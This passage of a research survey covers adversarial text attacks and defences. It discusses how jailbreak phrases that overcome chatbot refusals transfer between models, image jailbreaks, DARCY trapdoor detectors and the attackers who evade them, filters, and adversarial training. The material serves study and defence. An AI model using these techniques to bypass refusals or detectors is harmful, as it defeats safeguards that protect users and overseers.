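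The table doesn't show whether learning or the use of six surrogates explains the result, because it has no row for a search that attacks the same six surrogates and then transfers its texts. The word-count column does show how much comes from shared data alone. On film reviews, counting words without any surrogate achieved nine tenths of what the six models achieved. As with other text attacks, the altered texts may not keep their original meaning. One news story fooled all 63 models after "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush".

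### Transfer between language models

Unlike these classifiers, chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests, and their developers do this using different methods and often private data. Early reports suggested that a phrase optimized to overcome one model's refusals would also work on many others. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent.

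Later results are mixed. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies text that makes a model reason at unnecessary length. Text fitted on either of two open models, Llama or Qwen, lengthened the answers of OpenAI's models. Only the text fitted on Qwen worked against DeepSeek-R1, adding 260 tokens (word pieces) to the answer. The paper attributes such differences partly to how similarly the models split text into tokens, which was also the factor that mattered most among the 63 classifiers.

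Ball and colleagues used search attacks to fit 10,000 phrases on each of four chatbots, making every phrase for a single request. Some phrases also worked on other requests and other models, and a few failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. An attacker can therefore get a reusable phrase from a search by luck, without fitting it on many inputs. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a phrase carried over from one to the other. The phrases that carried over were mainly those that pushed the model's internal state furthest from the pattern associated with refusing.

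Ball and colleagues found that phrases fitted on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than phrases fitted on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Attacks on BERT and recurrent networks showed the same imbalance, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim model may do better with a surrogate that is hard to attack.

*Snare* (2026) gives weak evidence that small changes to a model can also break transfer. Phrases fitted on three base models failed on versions that the defenders had adapted with a small set of extra weights. But phrases fitted directly on the adapted versions failed as well, so these models resisted the attack in general.

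Images altered to make a vision-language model misbehave transfer even less readily. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer et al. (2025) significantly improved transfer to a chosen victim model by optimizing the image against a larger group of surrogate models, all highly similar to that victim.

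## Which attacks are easier to detect or to train against?

A universal trigger is the easiest of these attacks to detect, because the attacker adds the same words to every text. A trained generator is harder to detect because its output varies. Training a model on attack text helps against the same kind of attack but often does little against others. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the attacker could not adapt to the defence, and detection sometimes fell sharply when the attacker could.

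### What repetition costs the attacker

Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews a day and a certain three-word phrase normally appears once a month (both numbers are invented). If an attacker adds the phrase to 50 reviews in one day, the website can find it with a simple count of phrases and block it everywhere. A synonym search leaves no repeated phrase to count. It may change "contrived" to "engineered" in one review and "funny" to "comical" in the next, so blocking one altered text does not stop the others.

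Blocking a trigger early also eliminates its advantage in queries. By the earlier estimate, a trigger and TextFooler require the same total number of queries at about 5,000 film reviews. If the website blocks the phrase after 500, the attacker has used ten times as many queries per review as TextFooler would have.

A defender can prepare before any attack by running the trigger search on their own classifier several times and training a detector on the triggers it finds. Le and colleagues tested this method with a recurrent network, a convolutional network and BERT, each on four datasets. On three of the datasets, the detector caught 87% to 100% of triggered texts, but on the SST film reviews it caught only 37% to 68%. Le and colleagues explain that SST contains more accidental patterns, so the defender's own searches miss some of the triggers that an attacker can find.

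### Planting triggers for the attacker to find

Le and colleagues' defence, DARCY, is designed to control which triggers the attacker finds. The defender plants weaknesses called trapdoors in the classifier and watches for texts that use them. Security engineers call this kind of bait a honeypot.

The defender first chooses trapdoor words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for the positive label. After one round of ordinary training, DARCY draws a few hundred candidate words and adds each to texts with other labels. It keeps the word that moves the classifier's internal output furthest from what is typical for those labels. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the positive label, because the classifier would struggle to learn that it signals praise. Trapdoors for the same label must have similar embeddings, and those for different labels must be far apart so that they don't interfere.

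Next, the defender trains the classifier to react to the trapdoor. With $s$ for the trapdoor for label $L$, $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters and $\gamma$ for a weight, the training minimises:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log f_y(x) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{x:\, y \neq L} \log f_L(s \oplus x)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second is the trigger attacker's objective, except that the defender changes the classifier to suit a fixed phrase instead of changing the phrase to suit a fixed classifier. After this training, the trapdoor gives the attacker a very low loss, so a trigger search tends to end there. Planting the trapdoor in about a tenth of the eligible texts works well, but if the defender plants it in all of them, the detector may memorise the exact words.

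The detector is a second network that uses the classifier's last layer to estimate whether a text contains a trapdoor. The attacker's search often ends on a close neighbour of the trapdoor, so looking for the exact words would not be enough. On film reviews, finding five trapdoors per label took about 14 seconds and training the detector took 2 seconds. The classifier's F1 on ordinary texts stayed within two points of its original value.

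### Six attackers against DARCY

Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers with different knowledge and skills. The last column shows how many triggered texts the detector caught.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Triggered texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | runs the usual trigger search, unaware of the trapdoors | 95–100% with five trapdoors per label |
| Advanced | skips the 20 best candidate words at each step | 2–88% with one trapdoor, 72–100% with five |
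| Adaptive | builds a copy of the detector and avoids triggers that the copy flags | almost none with one trapdoor, about 90% with more than five, over 98% with ten or more |
| Advanced adaptive | combines the last two methods | up to 20% lower with five or fewer trapdoors, little or no loss with 15 |
| Oracle | reads the real detector and fits a trigger that evades it | much lower, whatever the number of trapdoors |
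| Black-box | fits the trigger on a stolen copy of the classifier | mixed: trapdoors carried over to some degree on three of four datasets |

The adaptive attacker runs the trigger search ten times, treats the results as suspected trapdoors and trains a copy of the detector on them. These runs reveal the trapdoor when each label has only one, but when each label has ten, they keep finding the same few and miss the rest. Running the search 20 times did not help the attacker much.

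DARCY's strength against this attacker therefore depends on how narrowly the attacker searches. Le and colleagues say they don't know whether trigger searches converge in the same way on other models and datasets. A method that produces more varied triggers, such as the text-generating network that Song and colleagues started from 256 different points, might uncover more trapdoors.

An attacker who can inspect DARCY's detector can add its output to the loss and search for a trigger that fools both the detector and the classifier. Using five trapdoors instead of one reduced the resulting drop in detection for the convolutional network but did not prevent it. DARCY does not make the classifier itself harder to fool, so a trigger that evades the detector can be as effective as it would be without DARCY. Deleting the trapdoors is harder for an attacker. Removing half of a convolutional classifier's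 parameters badly damaged the classifier, while the detector still worked well on every dataset except SST.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the paper's headline results suggest. The paper reports an average false-alarm rate below 1% against the novice attacker, but the twelve results it lists for five trapdoors average about 3%. At the higher rate, if one text in 1,000 carries a trigger, a detector raises about 31 false alarms for every attack it catches.

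Le and colleagues tested DARCY only against universal triggers. The trapdoors work because a trigger attacker may add any words. TextFooler can only swap words for near-synonyms, so it would rarely produce a trapdoor phrase like "queen gambit". A generator like MALCOM has more freedom and could learn to write trapdoor words if the attacker trained it against a classifier protected by DARCY.

### Spelling and topic filters

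A filter that catches one attack may be useless against another. Le and colleagues also tested triggers against a spelling recogniser, a network that looks for misspelled or manipulated words. On one set of film reviews, it flagged 54% of the triggered texts but also 43% of the ordinary ones. Trigger words are usually real words, so the recogniser has few misspellings to detect.

The same recogniser should be more useful against TextBugger, which misspells words on purpose. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee used the recogniser in a filter that removed a comment if it contained more than one suspicious word, or if its topical relevance to the article was more than 0.05 below the headline's. None of the attackers adapted to the filter, but MALCOM had an advantage because it already used the same relevance measure to choose among its own comments.

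HotFlip's success rate fell by about 66% and TextBugger's by about 68%, while MALCOM kept the highest success rate on both datasets. HotFlip changed only one word of a copied human comment, often to another correctly spelled word. The spelling recogniser removed about a third of these human comments even without an attack, so HotFlip's losses probably come partly from the comments it started with. MALCOM's comments passed the spelling check more often than the human comments, so a platform using this filter would block many real users' comments and let the strongest attack through.

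It is unclear how well MALCOM did without its style module. The paper states that its success rate fell to "only 0.64%", but this may mean 64%, because the paper's tables give success rates as fractions under a heading with a percent sign (0.986 for this version before the filter).

The higher figure fits the other results better. On GossipCop, comments from this version scored 0.659 for topical relevance, against 0.565 for HotFlip's. A network that repeats a few common words is also unlikely to misspell them. The filter should therefore have removed fewer of these comments than of HotFlip's, rather than nearly all of them. If the rate was 64%, the style module prevented a loss of about a third of the attack's success.

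A filter trained on MALCOM's output does only moderately better. Le, Wang and Lee estimate that their word-use classifier, which is 68% accurate, would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of human ones. If the attacker posts one comment for every real one, the filter leaves about 43 malicious comments per 100 real ones. At that ratio, they estimate, MALCOM would still succeed about 80% of the time. The attacker could also restore the original ratio by posting 2.3 times as many comments, or train the generator to evade the filter, but the experiment tested neither. A reused generator leaves a recognisable style, but this is much weaker evidence than a repeated phrase.

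### Training on paraphrases

A defender can also make the model itself more robust by training it on attack text with the correct labels. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of text $x_i$, this adversarial training minimises:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} \Big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \ell(f(\tilde{x}_i), y_i)\Big]$$

In the simplest version, the defender generates the attacked texts once and never updates them. Gan and Ng did this by adding 25,000 questions that their paraphrase network had written, and that no one had checked, to the training data of each question-answering system. To prepare the systems for the 56 harder questions, they made a second set of 25,000, in which the network built each paraphrase around words found near a plausible wrong answer. The table gives F1 before and after retraining.

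| System | 1,062 paraphrases: before | After | 56 rewritten questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.63 | 88.62 | 63.18 | 73.85 |
| DrQA | 74.25 | 75.00 | 48.94 | 49.86 |
| BiDAF | 73.51 | 75.94 | 38.30 | 47.49 |

Retraining recovered about a third of what BERT had lost on the ordinary paraphrases and two fifths of what it had lost on the harder questions. The second gain is encouraging because BERT was retrained on examples written by a network and tested on questions written by people. But it comes from only 56 questions. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 39 of them, up from 32, and DrQA to 23, up from 22. On the original SQuAD questions, F1 fell by at most 1.3 points. The test questions were fixed, so nobody looked for new paraphrases that would fool the retrained systems.

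Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, used the same two test sets but trained without paraphrases. During training, they replaced the vectors of randomly chosen words with the average of a few neighbouring words' vectors. They also penalised the model if this changed its internal representation of the text too much. The smaller version of BERT improved from 85.3 to 86.3 on the ordinary paraphrases, about the same gain as Gan and Ng achieved with BERT. On the 56 harder questions, it improved from 56.6 to 60.8.

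Using a larger model helped far more than this defensive training did. Without any defence, the larger version of BERT scored 79.6 on the harder questions, 23 points above the smaller one. The defence raised its score to 80.9, but a variant of the defence that altered only the questions lowered it to 78.0. Xu and colleagues warn that results on such a small test set fluctuate, and their test questions were also fixed.

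Iyyer and colleagues trained their classifiers on SCPN's paraphrases, then again counted an input as broken if any of its paraphrases fooled the retrained classifier. This gave the attacker slightly more freedom, because it could choose a different paraphrase than before, but only from the grammatical templates the defender had used in training.

| Task and attack | Inputs broken: before | After | Ordinary accuracy: before | After |
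|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SCPN | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Film reviews, back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Entailment, SCPN | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Entailment, back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Even when the training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, SCPN still caused errors on nearly a third of the film reviews. Iyyer and colleagues note that the experiment shows robustness only to the templates they used. Training on back-translated film reviews had almost no effect, which they attribute to those paraphrases' lack of grammatical variety.

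### Imitating human attackers

Defenders ultimately care about attacks that people will use. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on examples that people had written to fool a textual entailment model, then used its output to train the model further. The examples came from Adversarial NLI, a dataset collected over three rounds in which people tried to write a sentence whose relation to a given text the current model would misjudge. The first round contains 16,900 training examples.

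The generator was a T5 transformer. In the simpler method, it received the first sentence and the correct label and learned to write the second sentence the way a human attacker had. The other method added a small classifier that steered each word towards the correct label. The steered generator often recombined earlier attacks. For example, it merged a sentence about population growth in Nassau County with one about a mountain resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

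The table shows a BERT model's accuracy on human attacks from each round. The model trained first on ordinary entailment examples, then on human attacks from the first round plus any synthetic text named in the row.

| Added training text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
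| Simple imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| Steered imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |

Training on imitations of human attacks helped in every round, while training on text from the two search attacks made the model worse in the first two rounds. The row for ordinary examples shows that adding generated text is not enough and that the generator has to learn from attacks. Still, the task has three labels, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and even the best results on the later rounds are only about ten points above that.

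Label quality explains only part of the difference. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method, the labels were correct for 78% of the steered generator's examples, 51% of TextFooler's and 39% of the simpler generator's. Yet the simpler generator's text still made a much better training set than TextFooler's. TextFooler also fooled the models more often than either generator did, so a defender can't choose training text by picking the attack with the highest success rate.

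The method needs a fair number of human attacks to learn from. With 1,024 attacks, the simpler generator raised accuracy to 36.5% in the second round and 36.1% in the third, but with 100 it did not improve accuracy. On a second task, detecting hate speech, the steered generator's gains in the later rounds were about the same size as the variation between training runs.

The later rounds test robustness to new human attacks, but people wrote those attacks against other models before Sinha and colleagues trained theirs, so the attackers did not adapt to this defence. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people might find new weaknesses in the improved model.

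### Training the attacker and the defender together

A defender can make a model harder to fool by updating the attack texts as the model changes during training. With a search attack, the defender must search again for every training text. For the 2,972 film reviews that Roth and colleagues trained on, one pass of TextFooler at 52 queries per review would take about 155,000 queries. A generator can write a new version of each review in one step, but it also needs updating, and if it starts repeating a few phrases, the model learns to resist only those.

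Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search attack with a learned component to train a detector of machine-written text in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. A small network uses gradients from a surrogate model to learn which words matter most to the detector. The attack replaces those words one at a time until the detector classifies the machine-written text as human, then restores every original word it can while still fooling the detector. The learned component only chooses where to edit, so the attack is still a search under the definitions used here.

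The attacker and the detector update in the same training step, so the detector trains on easy attacks first and harder ones later, instead of a fixed set. Li and colleagues tested the trained detector against ten ways of altering text, such as editing and paraphrasing, and six adversarial attacks. The average attack success rate was 5.53%, 0.67 percentage points lower than against the best earlier defence. When they compared their own attack with other attacks, it succeeded 96.58% of the time.

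The attacker adapted to the detector throughout training. In the tests, attacks that query the detector could adjust each text based on its output, while the simpler alterations did not depend on the detector. RADAR, an earlier defence, also trains a detector against an opponent, in its case a paraphraser. Li and colleagues argue that RADAR protects mainly against attacks the defender knows. Their average does not show whether training against a search protects a detector from a paraphraser that an attacker later tunes to evade it.
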